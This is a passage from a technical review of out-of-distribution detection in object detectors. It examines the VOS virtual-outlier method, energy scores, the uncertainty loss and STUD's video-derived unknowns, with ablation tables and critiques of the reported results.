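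On four image-classification tasks, Karzanov and Detyniecki's method had an average AUROC of 93.47%, compared with 86.21% for VOS and 84.64% for a classifier trained without outliers. Their method differs from VOS in the distance, the direction and the loss, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distance. On one task, which used defective industrial products as unknowns, VOS did worse than the classifier trained without outliers, with an AUROC of 80.37% against 94.86%.

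In *VMF-GOS*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) scale features to length 1. They show that a measure of displacement from the class mean approximately follows the same distribution as the sum of squares above, with one fewer dimension. To create an outlier, they draw a value of this measure between two and three standard deviations above its average. In 1,024 dimensions, this value would be between about 1,114 and 1,159, so their outliers would lie slightly closer to the class mean than those of VOS. The method doesn't need a pool of 10,000 draws.

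### Keeping one outlier or ten

Du and colleagues tested several values of t on Pascal VOC, with the pool fixed at 10,000 draws. These are most of their results:

| Outliers kept per class (t) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.41 | 54.69 | 48.7 |
| 2 | 82.31 | 57.96 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 82.20 | 62.39 | 48.3 |
| 4 | 80.86 | 69.72 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 78.66 | 57.57 | 48.7 |
| 8 | 79.53 | 60.12 | 48.8 |
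| 10 | 74.33 | 76.25 | 47.2 |

AUROC falls by nine points between t = 1 and t = 10. That is far more than the 1.2-point standard deviation between runs in the main experiment, so keeping fewer outliers probably helps. FPR95 is much more erratic: it rises to 69.72% at t = 4 and drops back to 57.57% at t = 5, which suggests that chance strongly affects single rows.

It's hard to believe that a larger t lowers AUROC by nine points because it lets in outliers that are too close to the class. Du and colleagues present t in this way, as a stand-in for the threshold ε, but the change in distance is small. The tenth least likely of 10,000 draws has a squared distance of about 1,170, compared with 1,200 for the least likely. The distances are 34.2 and 34.7, a difference of little more than 1%.

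Raising t from 1 to 10 also increases the number of outliers per step from 20 to 200. Whether this gives them more weight depends on how the loss combines them with the real objects. Du and colleagues' formula averages over outliers and real objects separately, so the balance would stay the same. The pytorch-ood code, which follows their script for image classifiers, takes one average over both groups. With ten classes and 128 real images in a batch, outliers would make up 7% of that average at t = 1 and 44% at t = 10. If the detector's code does the same, the ablation may mostly measure how heavily training should weight the outliers.

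Keeping ten outliers from a pool of 100,000 could separate the two explanations. They would lie about as far out as the single outlier from 10,000, or farther, so any loss of AUROC would have to come from using more outliers.

Another reason for caution is that the table's "unknown" images, like those for the queue lengths, were Pascal VOC validation images with speckle noise, according to a footnote by Du and colleagues. Using them keeps the test sets out of the tuning, which is good practice, but the best t for real unknown objects might be different.

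The instructions for the released code, in a copy hosted by ecosyste.ms, appear to contradict the footnote by describing the OpenImages splits as those "used in our paper for hyperparameter tuning". OpenImages is one of the two sources of unknown objects in the final tests, so tuning on it would inflate the OpenImages results but would not affect the COCO results. The footnote is probably more reliable because it is more specific and refers directly to the tuning tables.

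### Improbable for one class, probable for another

VOS ranks each sampled vector only by its likelihood under the Gaussian that produced it. Kumar and colleagues object that a vector with a low likelihood for class A may have a high likelihood for class B. Training on it would then lead the detector to score ordinary objects of class B as outliers.

The objection is serious in one dimension. In the earlier example, cars have a mean of 4, traffic lights have a mean of 10 and the shared standard deviation is 1.29. The least likely of 10,000 car draws lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, at either −1 or 9. A vector at 9 is only 0.8 standard deviations from the traffic lights' mean, so about half of the "car" outliers would be typical traffic-light features.

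In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction almost never leads to another class. Let Δ be the Mahalanobis distance between the means of classes A and B. An outlier with a squared distance of 1,200 from A then has this squared distance from B:

D_B(v)² ≈ 1,200 + Δ² + 2.17 Δ g

Here g is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and it is negative when the outlier points towards B. Even at g = −3, a level reached about once in 740 draws, the total is at least about 1,190 for any Δ. A typical draw from B has a squared distance of 1,024. Under the fitted Gaussians, an outlier for one class is therefore an outlier for all or nearly all of them.

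Kumar and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for their objection. The first is the likelihood histograms, in which VOS's Gaussians separated Pascal VOC objects, background patches and synthetic outliers poorly. But the histograms compare whole groups and do not show that any outlier landed in another class. Heavy tails would also make the groups overlap, as would the extra distance of validation objects that were never in the queues.

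The second is an experiment with a modified version, VOS+, which computes each outlier's likelihood under every class and rejects it if another class gives a higher value than its own. All three rows below are for detectors trained on Pascal VOC with the same backbone, RegNetX-4.0GF:

| Detector | FPR95 on COCO / OpenImages (%) | AUROC on COCO / OpenImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VOS, as Du and colleagues reported it | 47.77 / 48.33 | 89.00 / 87.59 |
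| VOS, as Kumar and colleagues reran it | 48.22 / 52.74 | 89.04 / 85.97 |
| VOS+ | 45.59 / 47.96 | 89.40 / 87.19 |

VOS+ beats the rerun of VOS on every measure, but the evidence for an improvement is limited. On OpenImages, its FPR95 is 4.78 points lower than the rerun's, but the rerun's is 4.41 points higher than the published result. VOS+ therefore has almost the same FPR95 as the published VOS, and its AUROC is slightly lower. The two-to-three-point improvement on COCO is more convincing, although Kumar and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for this comparison. The extra check also tripled the training time, from 2.43 to 7.38 hours.

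The check probably makes little difference. By the formula above, when two class means are 5 units apart, only about 1% of one class's outliers are more likely under the other class. At 2 units the figure is 18%, but two classes that close would overlap heavily, and the detector would often confuse them. Kumar and colleagues do not report what share of outliers VOS+ rejected, which would show how much the check matters.

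The objection is more serious if it concerns class B's real features, which may spread more widely than the shared covariance implies. VOS+ relies on the same Gaussians, so it would miss an outlier that fell among those features. One version of Karzanov and Detyniecki's loss models each class's spread separately and compares each outlier with the class that fits it best. Kumar and colleagues' own method replaces the Gaussians with a single learned density for all classes.

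## Training the uncertainty head on energy scores

To learn from virtual outliers, the detector needs a single number per box that training can push in opposite directions for real objects and outliers. VOS uses the energy score. A small network, the uncertainty head, turns this score into a probability that the box holds a known object.

### The energy of a set of class scores

For class scores f₁ to f_K, the energy is:

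E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

Suppose a detector with three known classes gives an object scores of 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1, so the energy is −6.0. The flatter scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a sum of 3.98 and an energy of −1.4. A lower energy means a more familiar object. The largest score dominates the sum, so the energy is usually close to minus that score.

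Softmax confidence also separates these two boxes, at 0.99 and 0.41. The two measures can disagree, though, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, while energy also depends on their overall level. Adding 5 to each of the flat scores leaves the top probability at 0.41 but lowers the energy to −6.4, below that of the confident box.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as an OOD score for trained classifiers. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have nearly equal softmax confidences, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sources of unknown images, switching from softmax to energy cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, and on photographs of textures it fell by three points. Du and colleagues found a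 similar result in a detector trained on Pascal VOC without outliers. With COCO as the source of unknown objects, FPR95 fell from 70.99% to 56.89%, while AUROC went from 83.45% to 83.69%.

Like softmax confidence, energy can be misleading far from the training data. Doubling a region feature turns class scores of 6, 1 and 0 into 12, 2 and 0, which lowers the energy from about −6 to −12 and makes the feature appear even more in-distribution.

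### Energy and density

Du and colleagues justify using the energy as a stand-in for the density of the data, which would be low for unknown objects. The idea goes back to *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019), which interprets exp(f_k)/Z as the joint density of an input x and class k, where Z is an unknown constant. Summing over the classes gives log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the usual reason for ignoring Z, which is that it is the same for every input and so doesn't affect how inputs rank by density.

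This defence works only if training has made the scores represent a density, and ordinary classification training does not. Adding any number c(x) to all the class scores for an input leaves the class probabilities and the classification loss unchanged, but lowers the energy by c(x). For an ordinary classifier, the relation is therefore:

log p(x) = −E(x) + u(x)

where u(x) is unknown and can differ from one input to the next, so it can change the ranking. Grathwohl and colleagues were aware of this freedom and made use of it, training the scores to fit the density of the images as well as their labels. VOS has no such step.

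Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of known objects. This is true at least when the correct class already has the highest score, because a small gradient step on the scores then lowers the energy. But ordinary training does not determine the energy of anything outside the training set. Li, Lu and colleagues argue more broadly in *Position* that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot be expected to identify OOD inputs.

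Training on outliers removes much of the ambiguity, because shifting all the scores for an input now changes the loss. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at the optimum of an earlier energy loss from Liu and colleagues, the negative energy increases linearly with the probability that an input came from the training data rather than the outliers. VOS uses a logistic loss, whose ideal output is the logarithm of the ratio between the density of known objects and the density of virtual outliers. So even a perfectly trained VOS detector would measure only whether a box resembles known objects more than it resembles virtual outliers. An unknown object, such as a moose, would get a suitable score only if its feature fell on the outliers' side of the boundary.

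### Learned class weights

In the detector, VOS gives each class a weight, which it learns along with everything else:

E = −log Σ_k w_k exp(f_k)

A weight of w_k has the same effect on the energy as adding log w_k to the score of class k, but it does not change the predicted label. In the first example, a weight of 2 on the leading class would lower the energy from −6.0 to −6.7.

Du and colleagues introduce the class weights because detection datasets are imbalanced. A driving dataset has far more cars than trains, so the detector may learn to give cars higher scores. A single cut-off on the unweighted energy would then reject many real trains. Larger weights for rare classes could correct this.

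However, the learned weights may do the opposite. On BDD100K, Du and colleagues report that the weights show "a consistent trend" with the number of training objects per class. If common classes got the larger weights, as this wording suggests, the weights act more like prior odds, so a box that resembles a car needs less evidence to pass as known than one that resembles a train. That could still improve FPR95, because most known detections belong to common classes, but the detector would flag more real trains as unknown. Du and colleagues do not report the per-class results that would show whether this happens.

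A negative weight could make the logarithm undefined. The pytorch-ood code prevents this by passing the weights through a ReLU, so a class whose weight falls to zero or below contributes nothing to the energy.

### The uncertainty loss

In the outlier stage of training, VOS computes an energy for each virtual outlier from its class scores, just as for a real object. The uncertainty head φ then maps the energy to a single number. It has two layers, with 512 hidden units and a ReLU between them. The probability that the object is in-distribution is:

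p = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E)))

The uncertainty loss is the ordinary logistic loss for telling two groups apart:

L_uncertainty = (average of −log p over real objects) + (average of −log(1 − p) over virtual outliers)

Suppose the head has learned φ(E) = E + 4. The confident box from the earlier example, with an energy of −6.0, gets p = 0.88, and the flat one, with −1.4, gets p = 0.07. If the first is a real object and the second an outlier, their losses are small (0.13 and 0.07). If the first is the outlier and the second the real object, the losses are 2.1 and 2.7, and training changes their energies, the head or both.

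According to the copy of the project's instructions hosted by ecosyste.ms, the uncertainty head was a logistic regression until May 2022, when a two-layer network replaced it and was "slightly better". The pytorch-ood documentation still suggests a single linear layer.

Du and colleagues derive this loss from a simpler objective that counts mistakes, and their formula for it contains an error. The text says that real objects should have negative energy and outliers positive energy. The printed objective is:

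1{E(v) > 0} + 1{E(x) ≤ 0}

averaged over outliers v and real objects x, where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Minimising this would penalise exactly the outcomes that the text asks for, so both inequalities should be reversed. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, repeats the formula unchanged. The error has no practical effect, because the logistic loss that VOS actually minimises has the right signs.

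The cut-off at zero doesn't matter in practice either, because the head learns its own cut-off, which was −4 in the illustration. Energy is positive only when the exponentials add up to less than 1, which with unit weights requires every class score to be negative. Both boxes in the example have negative energy, although one is much less familiar than the other.

The full training loss is:

loss = classification loss + box loss + β × L_uncertainty

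with β = 0.1. The third term joins two-thirds of the way through training, at iteration 12,000 of 18,000 on Pascal VOC and 60,000 of 90,000 on BDD100K. When Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, retrained VOS on Pascal VOC with its original settings, the learning rate dropped tenfold at step 12,000 and again at 16,000. The outlier stage therefore runs entirely at a tenth of the starting rate or less.

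The uncertainty loss has one term for virtual outliers and one for real objects. A virtual outlier is not computed from an image, so its term updates only the class weights in the last layer and the uncertainty head. The term for real objects can also update the backbone and the layers that compute region features.

At test time, the detector computes p for every box it predicts and accepts the box as known if p is at least γ. Du and colleagues set γ so that 95% of known objects pass, so it need not be close to 0.5. Because the two halves of the loss carry equal weight, a p of 0.88 means an estimated 88% chance that a box holds a known object when known objects and virtual outliers are equally common. This is not the real chance on the road, where unknown objects such as moose are rarer and may not resemble the virtual outliers.

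### Other versions of the loss

Du and colleagues compared their loss with three alternatives, using a ResNet-50 backbone and unknown objects from COCO. The first row is a baseline, the energy score of a detector trained without outliers.

| Training | Pascal VOC: FPR95 / AUROC / mAP (%) | BDD100K: FPR95 / AUROC / mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 56.89 / 83.69 / 48.7 | 60.06 / 77.48 / 31.2 |
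| Squared hinge loss | 49.75 / 87.90 / 46.5 | 54.29 / 83.47 / 29.5 |
| Constant class weights | 51.59 / 88.64 / 48.9 | 49.25 / 85.35 / 30.9 |
| Outliers as an extra class | 65.25 / 85.26 / 47.0 | 52.98 / 85.91 / 30.1 |
| Full VOS | 47.53 / 88.70 / 48.9 | 44.27 / 86.87 / 31.3 |

The squared hinge loss comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it with real outlier images. It penalises a known object whose energy is above one margin and an outlier whose energy is below another. On CIFAR-10, it gave a lower average FPR95 than outlier exposure, 3.32% compared with 8.53%. However, the margins have to be chosen, and Liu and colleagues searched over 12 pairs. The logistic loss avoids this search because it has no margins.

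VOS's loss may also be more accurate than the hinge loss, but this is less certain. It beat the hinge loss by ten points of FPR95 on BDD100K, but by only 2.2 on Pascal VOC, less than VOS's standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. Du and colleagues do not give the margins they used for the hinge loss, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap on BDD100K. The hinge loss also lowered mAP by about two points on both datasets, far more than the variation between VOS runs.

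Treating outliers as an extra "unknown" class did worst on Pascal VOC. Its FPR95 was higher than with no outliers, though its AUROC was slightly better. Du and colleagues say the extra class makes classification harder, and the lower mAP supports this. An outlier drawn from the "car" Gaussian resembles a car, and this version makes the classifier itself label the two differently, while full VOS leaves that distinction to a separate head.

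### Where the improvement comes from

The head itself probably doesn't improve FPR95 or AUROC, which depend only on how a method ranks detections. If φ always increases with energy, ranking detections by p gives the same order as ranking them by energy, so both measures stay the same.

A two-layer network could also learn a curve that goes up and then down, which would change the order. But the published tools don't seem to rely on this. The instructions hosted by ecosyste.ms are to evaluate VOS detectors with an option called "energy", and PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.webo* scores inputs by their weighted energy without any head.

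If the head is monotonically increasing, any benefit must come from how training changes the features, the class scores and the class weights. The version with constant weights ranks boxes by the same plain energy as the detector trained without outliers, but its AUROC was about eight points higher on BDD100K and five on Pascal VOC, so training must have improved the features, the last layer or both. Learning the class weights added 1.5 points of AUROC on BDD100K and almost nothing on Pascal VOC, although it cut FPR95 by four to five points on both.

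Isaac-Medina and colleagues replicated the improvement on Pascal VOC. Their retrained VOS detector had an FPR95 of 50.29% and an AUROC of 87.77% on COCO, still much better than the detector trained without outliers.

Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave a less encouraging result, with an average FPR95 of 33.30% over five sources of unknown images. Liu and colleagues' published figures for plain energy, without any outlier training, average 34.1% on what appear to be the same five sources. The comparison is rough because the networks came from different training runs, but it suggests a much smaller gain than the eight points that Du and colleagues reported for the same type of network over six sources.

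It is also unclear how virtual outliers improve the features, because energy is poorly suited to separating the outliers from real objects. Ideally, the detector would learn a closed boundary around each class and treat everything outside as unknown. An energy cut-off cannot produce such a boundary in the space of region features. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so the features with energy above any cut-off form a single convex region, and the known classes have to lie outside it. If a feature lies beyond the cars, where the "car" score is even higher and the other scores are equal, it counts as more familiar than the cars themselves.

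About half of the virtual outliers for cars lie on that side, because VOS displaces them in random directions. The slightly wider spread of their class scores also lowers their average energy, because of convexity, so under the fitted Gaussian they look very slightly more familiar than ordinary objects.

A head whose output rises steadily with its input can therefore separate virtual outliers from real objects well only if the real features don't follow the Gaussian. Du and colleagues do not report how well the trained head separates the two.

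Isaac-Medina and colleagues identify a further limitation, which is that a feature can change in most directions without changing its energy. On Pascal VOC, the last layer reduces 1,024 numbers to 20 known-class scores, so at least 1,004 independent directions have no effect on those scores. An unknown animal whose feature differed from a horse's only in those directions would get the same energy as the horse. Virtual outliers are displaced across all 1,024 directions, so on average only about 2% of the squared Mahalanobis distance that makes them improbable can affect the energy, or 1% with BDD100K's ten classes.

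They tried to reduce this blind spot with an extra linear layer that shrinks the feature to 768, 512 or 256 numbers, and with penalties that make the last layer more sensitive in its weakest directions. The version they judged best lowered FPR95 from 50.29% to 47.47% on COCO and from 53.09% to 49.36% on OpenImages. But they picked it from 11 variants, each trained with one random seed, and the gains are not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

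Despite its name, the extra "null space reduction" layer also cannot reduce the null space of the original features. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the same number of directions in the 1,024-number feature still have no effect on the energy. The layer does change the space in which VOS draws its outliers. With 256 numbers, about 8% of an outlier's squared distance can affect the energy. Peng and colleagues address the problem more directly by applying a contrastive loss to the features themselves, where a difference in any direction can affect the loss.

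### Loss weight and starting iteration

Du and colleagues call their uncertainty loss "completely hyperparameter-free". That is true of the margins, but the result is sensitive to the weight β. These figures are for Pascal VOC, where the unknowns were again validation images with speckle noise:

| β | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82.64 | 59.20 | 48.8 |
| 0.05 | 83.27 | 57.21 | 48.9 |
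| 0.1 | 83.41 | 54.69 | 48.7 |
| 0.15 | 77.47 | 59.32 | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 57.46 | 99.33 | 36.4 |

When the extra loss is weighted at β = 0.5, the detector loses a quarter of its mAP and classifies nearly every detection on the noisy images as known. Even raising β from the chosen value of 0.1 to 0.15 lowers AUROC by six points, so anyone training VOS on a new dataset would probably have to tune β again.

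The starting iteration matters less, as long as it is not too early. Starting at 10,000 instead of 12,000 improved FPR95 from 54.69% to 49.55%, but every start at 8,000 or earlier lowered AUROC by more than 2.5 points. Du and colleagues attribute this drop to poorly separated early features. The learning rate may also be a cause, because an early start exposes the detector to thousands of steps of outlier training at the full rate.

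Very light outlier training gave almost as high an AUROC as the standard settings, which reached 83.41%. Starting the training at iteration 16,000 leaves only 2,000 steps, at a hundredth of the initial learning rate if the schedule was the one Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe, but AUROC was still 82.70%. With β = 0.01 it was 82.64%. Perhaps a small amount of outlier training is enough, or perhaps a detector without any would have scored about as well on noisy images, in which case these tables show little about what the training adds. A row for β = 0 would distinguish the two explanations, but neither the original tables nor the versions in Du's dissertation include one.

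## Taking unknown objects from video frames

Driving videos contain many unlabelled objects, such as billboards, trees, street lights and traffic cones. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduce spatial-temporal unknown distillation (STUD), which uses these as training examples of unknown objects in place of VOS's Gaussian samples. STUD keeps the energy score and a version of the uncertainty loss from VOS. Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li worked on both methods.

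STUD needs video only for training. The finished detector judges boxes in single photographs, just as a VOS detector does.

### From key frame to unknown feature

Each training example consists of a key frame and three reference frames, which STUD picks at random from the nine frames before it and the nine after. BDD100K's tracking videos have five labelled frames per second, so the reference frames are less than two seconds away and mostly show the same stretch of street. STUD then makes one unknown feature for every known object in the key frame:

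1. The region proposal network suggests boxes in all four frames, and STUD keeps those whose objectness exceeds a threshold.
2. In each reference frame, STUD computes the energy of every remaining proposal, ranks them and keeps the 40th to 60th percentile. If each frame has 100 proposals, this leaves 20 per frame and 60 candidates in all.
3. A small encoder (two convolutional layers followed by average pooling) turns each proposal's feature h into a vector ĥ. STUD computes the squared distance between known object i and each candidate j: s_ij = ‖ĥ_i − ĥ_j‖².
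4. The distances become weights that add up to 1: α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).
5. The unknown feature for object i is the weighted average of the candidates' original features: o_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j.

The energy filter in step 2 is meant to remove proposals with low energy, which are probably known objects, and those with very high energy, which are probably plain background that the detector would quickly learn to recognise.

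Suppose the known object is a car, and a trailer, a traffic light and a billboard lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from it. The exponentials of these squared distances are 2.7, 7.4 and 148.4, so the weights are about 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, and the weighted average comes almost entirely from the billboard.

How much one candidate dominates depends on the scale of the encoder's output. If that output doubled, the squared distances would become 4, 8 and 20, and the billboard's weight would exceed 0.9999. If the squared distances were ten times smaller than in the first example, the weights would be 0.28, 0.31 and 0.42, so all three candidates would contribute substantially. The formula has no temperature parameter, which is the usual way to control this.

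The encoder also has no separate training objective. It affects the loss only through the weights, so any gradient that reaches it pushes the weights toward making the unknown feature easier to tell from known objects. That could work against the filter, which is meant to keep the unknowns from being too easy to distinguish.

STUD's uncertainty head is simpler than the two-layer network in VOS. It has one learned number, θ:

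p = 1 / (1 + exp(θE))

The formula as printed has no constant term, so p is 0.5 at zero energy for any θ. With a positive θ, training pushes known objects towards negative energy and unknown ones towards positive energy. The VOS head, by contrast, can learn a cut-off other than zero.

STUD's unknown features come from real images, unlike VOS's virtual outliers, so their loss can also update the backbone unless the code blocks that gradient. Training STUD on BDD100K took 10.1 hours, a modest increase over the 9.1 hours for an ordinary detector on the same four graphics cards.

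### Which settings worked

Du and colleagues tested each design choice on BDD100K with a ResNet-50 backbone. They took unknown objects from COCO and from nuImages, another driving dataset. Across three runs of the full method, the standard deviation on COCO was 2.2 points for FPR95 and 0.6 points for AUROC. On nuImages, it was 3.0 points for FPR95 and 0.7 points for AUROC.

The energy filter made a clear difference:

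| Proposals kept, by energy percentile | FPR95 on COCO / nuImages (%) | AUROC on COCO / nuImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.23 / 83.54 | 82.87 / 72.29 |
| 0–20 | 61.41 / 82.33 | 83.66 / 74.86 |
| 20–40 | 57.73 / 82.13 | 85.43 / 74.09 |
| 40–60 | 52.18 / 77.57 | 85.67 / 75.67 |
| 60–80 | 62.29 / 85.12 | 83.47 / 73.44 |
| 80–100 | 65.86 / 88.47 | 82.46 / 72.50 |

The middle band did best on every measure, though its AUROC on COCO was barely higher than that of the band below. The least familiar fifth of proposals did worst on nearly every measure, which supports the idea that the detector learns little from easy unknowns.

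In the 0–20 row, AUROC on COCO was 83.66%, about ten points above the 73.75% that the energy score reached on a detector trained without any unknowns. This is surprising because, if the ranking runs from low energy to high, these proposals look the most like known objects. Many of them are presumably cars and pedestrians, and training the detector to call them unknown should have made it worse. Much of STUD's benefit therefore may not depend on whether the objects it labels unknown really are.

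Using three reference frames instead of one raised AUROC on COCO by 5.24 points, from about 80.4% to 85.67%. Using more than three lowered it, and Du and colleagues suspect that redundant features are the cause. They credit the gain to greater diversity, but frames within two seconds of the key frame cannot contain many new objects.

The one-frame result also casts doubt on the value of blending. Using unblended objects from the middle energy band gave an AUROC of 83.60%, about three points higher than blending objects within a single frame.

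Drawing the three frames from the whole video instead of from nearby lowered AUROC from 85.67% to 80.35%. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to distant frames showing different scenes, whose objects are too easy to tell from the known ones. Using these real objects also worked less well than adding noise to the features of known objects, which reached 83.64%.

The weight β of the uncertainty loss has a narrow optimum at 0.05. Moving it to 0.04 or 0.06 raised FPR95 by six to eight points on nuImages and by five to seven on COCO. The chosen weight for YouTube-VIS, a collection of general videos, was 0.02, so a new dataset would probably need its own search for β.

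Such a search needs labelled unknown objects. The ablations use the same COCO and nuImages test sets as the final comparison, and the final settings have the best FPR95 and AUROC in every table. If Du and colleagues chose the settings from these tables, the final figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. According to its paper, VOS avoided this problem by tuning on images with added noise.

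The form of the loss mattered more than any of these settings:

| Loss | FPR95 on COCO (%) | AUROC on COCO (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with learned θ | 52.18 | 85.67 | 30.5 |
| Logistic, without θ | 64.06 | 83.15 | 30.1 |
| Squared hinge | 74.73 | 74.32 | 30.2 |
| Unknowns as an extra class | 84.34 | 59.40 | 30.8 |

With the hinge loss, the video unknowns gave almost no gain in AUROC over training without unknowns. With an extra "unknown" class, AUROC fell to 59.40%, about 14 points below a detector trained without unknowns. Du and colleagues say the extra class makes objects harder to classify, but the detector with that class had the highest mAP in the table.

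Conflicting labels seem a more likely cause. Ordinary detector training assigns unlabelled proposals to the background class, so a billboard would count as "background" in a key frame and as "unknown" in a reference frame. VOS's sampled outliers do not create this conflict, and the extra-class version still reached 85.91% on BDD100K when trained with them.

An extra class can work when the training data labels unknown objects consistently. Ilyas and colleagues give their inserted objects boxes and a single shared label, and train the detector to find them as it does cars. They report that this class transfers to real obstacles.

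### What the unlabelled regions contain

STUD treats a proposal with moderate energy as an unknown object, but the proposal could instead contain a known object that the detector scores poorly, part of a known object, or empty road.

Because the filter uses ranks, it keeps a fifth of the proposals whatever the frame contains. If 60 of the 100 proposals in a frame of a traffic jam lie on cars and have the lowest energies, every proposal from rank 41 to rank 60 lies on a car. On an empty road, the proposals at those ranks might be patches of grass.

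STUD could avoid some of these mistakes by discarding candidates that overlap a labelled box, since all 273,406 BDD100K frames in the training set are labelled. The published procedure does not do this.

In *Large-Scale Object Mining for Object Discovery from Unlabeled Video*, Ošep, Voigtlaender and colleagues (2019) give an idea of what a class-blind search finds in street video. They tracked anything with a stable outline through recordings from Karlsruhe and labelled all 8,005 resulting tracks by hand. Of these, 2,405 were cars, 1,124 were greenery, 370 were windows and 272 were people. Only 100 were rubbish bins, a useful kind of unknown object. In a similar collection from Oxford, the third-largest category was wheels, which are parts of known objects. STUD uses a different proposal method, but its proposals probably include many of the same things.

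Object parts are a familiar problem for detectors that train on unlabelled regions. Cheng, Liu and Han (2024), in *UADet*, show confident proposals covering plain grass or only a bear's head, and warn against labelling either as a whole unknown object. Their detector uses a partial label instead:

unknown share = objectness × (1 − overlap with a labelled object)

The rest of the label goes to background, so a proposal with an objectness of 0.9 that overlaps a labelled person by 0.3 counts as 63% unknown and 37% background. STUD treats every blended feature as fully unknown.

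STUD uses BDD100K's tracking labels, which cover eight classes and leave out traffic lights and traffic signs. STUD may therefore treat the traffic light in our example frame as an unknown object, although it belongs to a known class for the VOS detector. This is consistent with the definition of OOD, but the two BDD100K experiments have different known and unknown classes.

STUD also measures distance from one known object at a time. If a pedestrian passes the energy filter, it may well be the candidate farthest from a car, and the detector then learns to treat the pedestrian's feature as unknown. Kumar and colleagues object to VOS because an outlier for one class might be typical of another. This objection applies more strongly to STUD, because its candidates are real objects rather than random displacements.

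### A blend of several objects

A weighted average of the features of a tree and a billboard may not resemble the features of any real object. STUD's encoder uses 3×3 convolutions, so the features it receives are apparently still spatial grids, taken before the fully connected layers. Averaging two such grids position by position is more like making a double exposure than creating an object halfway between the two.

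Blending may also make the unknowns easier to tell from known objects. Suppose two known objects have class scores of (6, 0) and (0, 6), each with an energy of about −6.0. If only a linear layer follows the blending, an even blend of the two would have scores of (3, 3) and an energy of about −3.7, so it would look much less familiar than either object. This might explain why even the most familiar-looking fifth of proposals made useful unknowns.

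That effect requires fairly even weights. With weights of 0.06 and 0.94, the energy would be about −5.6, close to that of a single object. Du and colleagues do not report how concentrated the weights were, but one comparison hints that a single object often dominated. Without the energy filter, STUD had an AUROC of 82.87% on COCO. Using only the farthest object in the reference frame gave 83.04%, a difference within the variation between runs.

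If one object dominates, the unknown is realistic but blending adds little diversity. The dominant object is also the candidate farthest from the known object, which conflicts with the purpose of the energy filter and the short time range, both meant to avoid unknowns that are too easy. Kumar and colleagues criticise STUD on this point, arguing that its background patches may lie far from the boundary between known and unknown objects. The weaker results for distant frames and high-energy proposals are consistent with their criticism, although neither result measures distance from the boundary.

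### Street lights in place of a moose

STUD finds its unknown objects in ordinary driving footage, so they are common ones. Road hazards are dangerous partly because they are rare. The method therefore works for hazards only if training the detector to flag common objects such as street lights as unknown also leads it to flag rare ones such as a moose.

Du and colleagues' first example is a deer that a detector labels as a pedestrian. A billboard seems a poor substitute for that deer, because lowering the detector's confidence in billboards may not correct the mistake if the deer's feature lies close to those of pedestrians.

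Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, distinguish unknown objects that appear unlabelled in the training images from those that are absent. They point out that the second case is more realistic, giving the electric scooter, a new kind of vehicle, as an example. They tested several detectors, but not STUD. One of them, OW-DETR++, picks out unlabelled regions and trains on them as unknown objects. Another, OpenDet, learns compact clusters for the known classes and uses no unlabelled regions.

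When the training images contained many of the unknown objects, OW-DETR++ had an unknown recall of 36.0%, compared with 14.5% for OpenDet. On road images whose training set contained none of the 113 unknown classes, OW-DETR++ had a recall of 74.5% and OpenDet 71.5%. Average precision for unknown objects, which also penalises false alarms, was 3.1% for OW-DETR++ and 9.3% for OpenDet.

The two tests use different images and classes, so the change in the gap only suggests that training on unlabelled objects helps mainly with similar objects. Ilyas and colleagues make the general point that outlier exposure works less well when the training outliers do not resemble the test ones.

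STUD's results do not show whether training on unknown objects from video helps most with test objects like those in the video. STUD did worse on nuImages, whose street scenes resemble its training video, than on COCO, with an FPR95 of 77.57% compared with 52.18%. Other methods also did worse on nuImages, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training unknowns with the difficulty of the test objects. A cleaner test would divide the unknown test objects into kinds that appear in BDD100K's videos and kinds that do not.

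Even for common objects, STUD does not correct the detector's tendency to treat unlabelled objects as background. *GOOD* (2022) points out that this tendency also suppresses similar objects at test time. STUD uses its unknown features only in the uncertainty loss, which does not reward the detector for drawing a box around an unlabelled object such as a billboard.

### Tracks, motion and retrieval

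Few later detectors have taken training outliers from neighbouring frames as STUD does. Kumar and colleagues trained on the same video datasets but sampled outliers from a learned density model. Other work has used video mainly to track unknown objects or to test how consistently a method finds them. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) introduces four benchmarks for marking obstacles across consecutive frames and compares 11 methods. *WayPOP* (November 2026) still had to add tracking to its open-set methods because they process one image at a time.

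Tracking could improve the selection of unknown objects. STUD does not check whether a proposal in one frame persists into the next, so a patch of shadow can count as an object. Ošep and colleagues required candidates to form stable tracks, which cut 100 proposals per frame to about 13. Only 9.3% of the Karlsruhe tracks drifted off their object. Tracking would still leave some unwanted regions, since greenery and windows also formed stable tracks.

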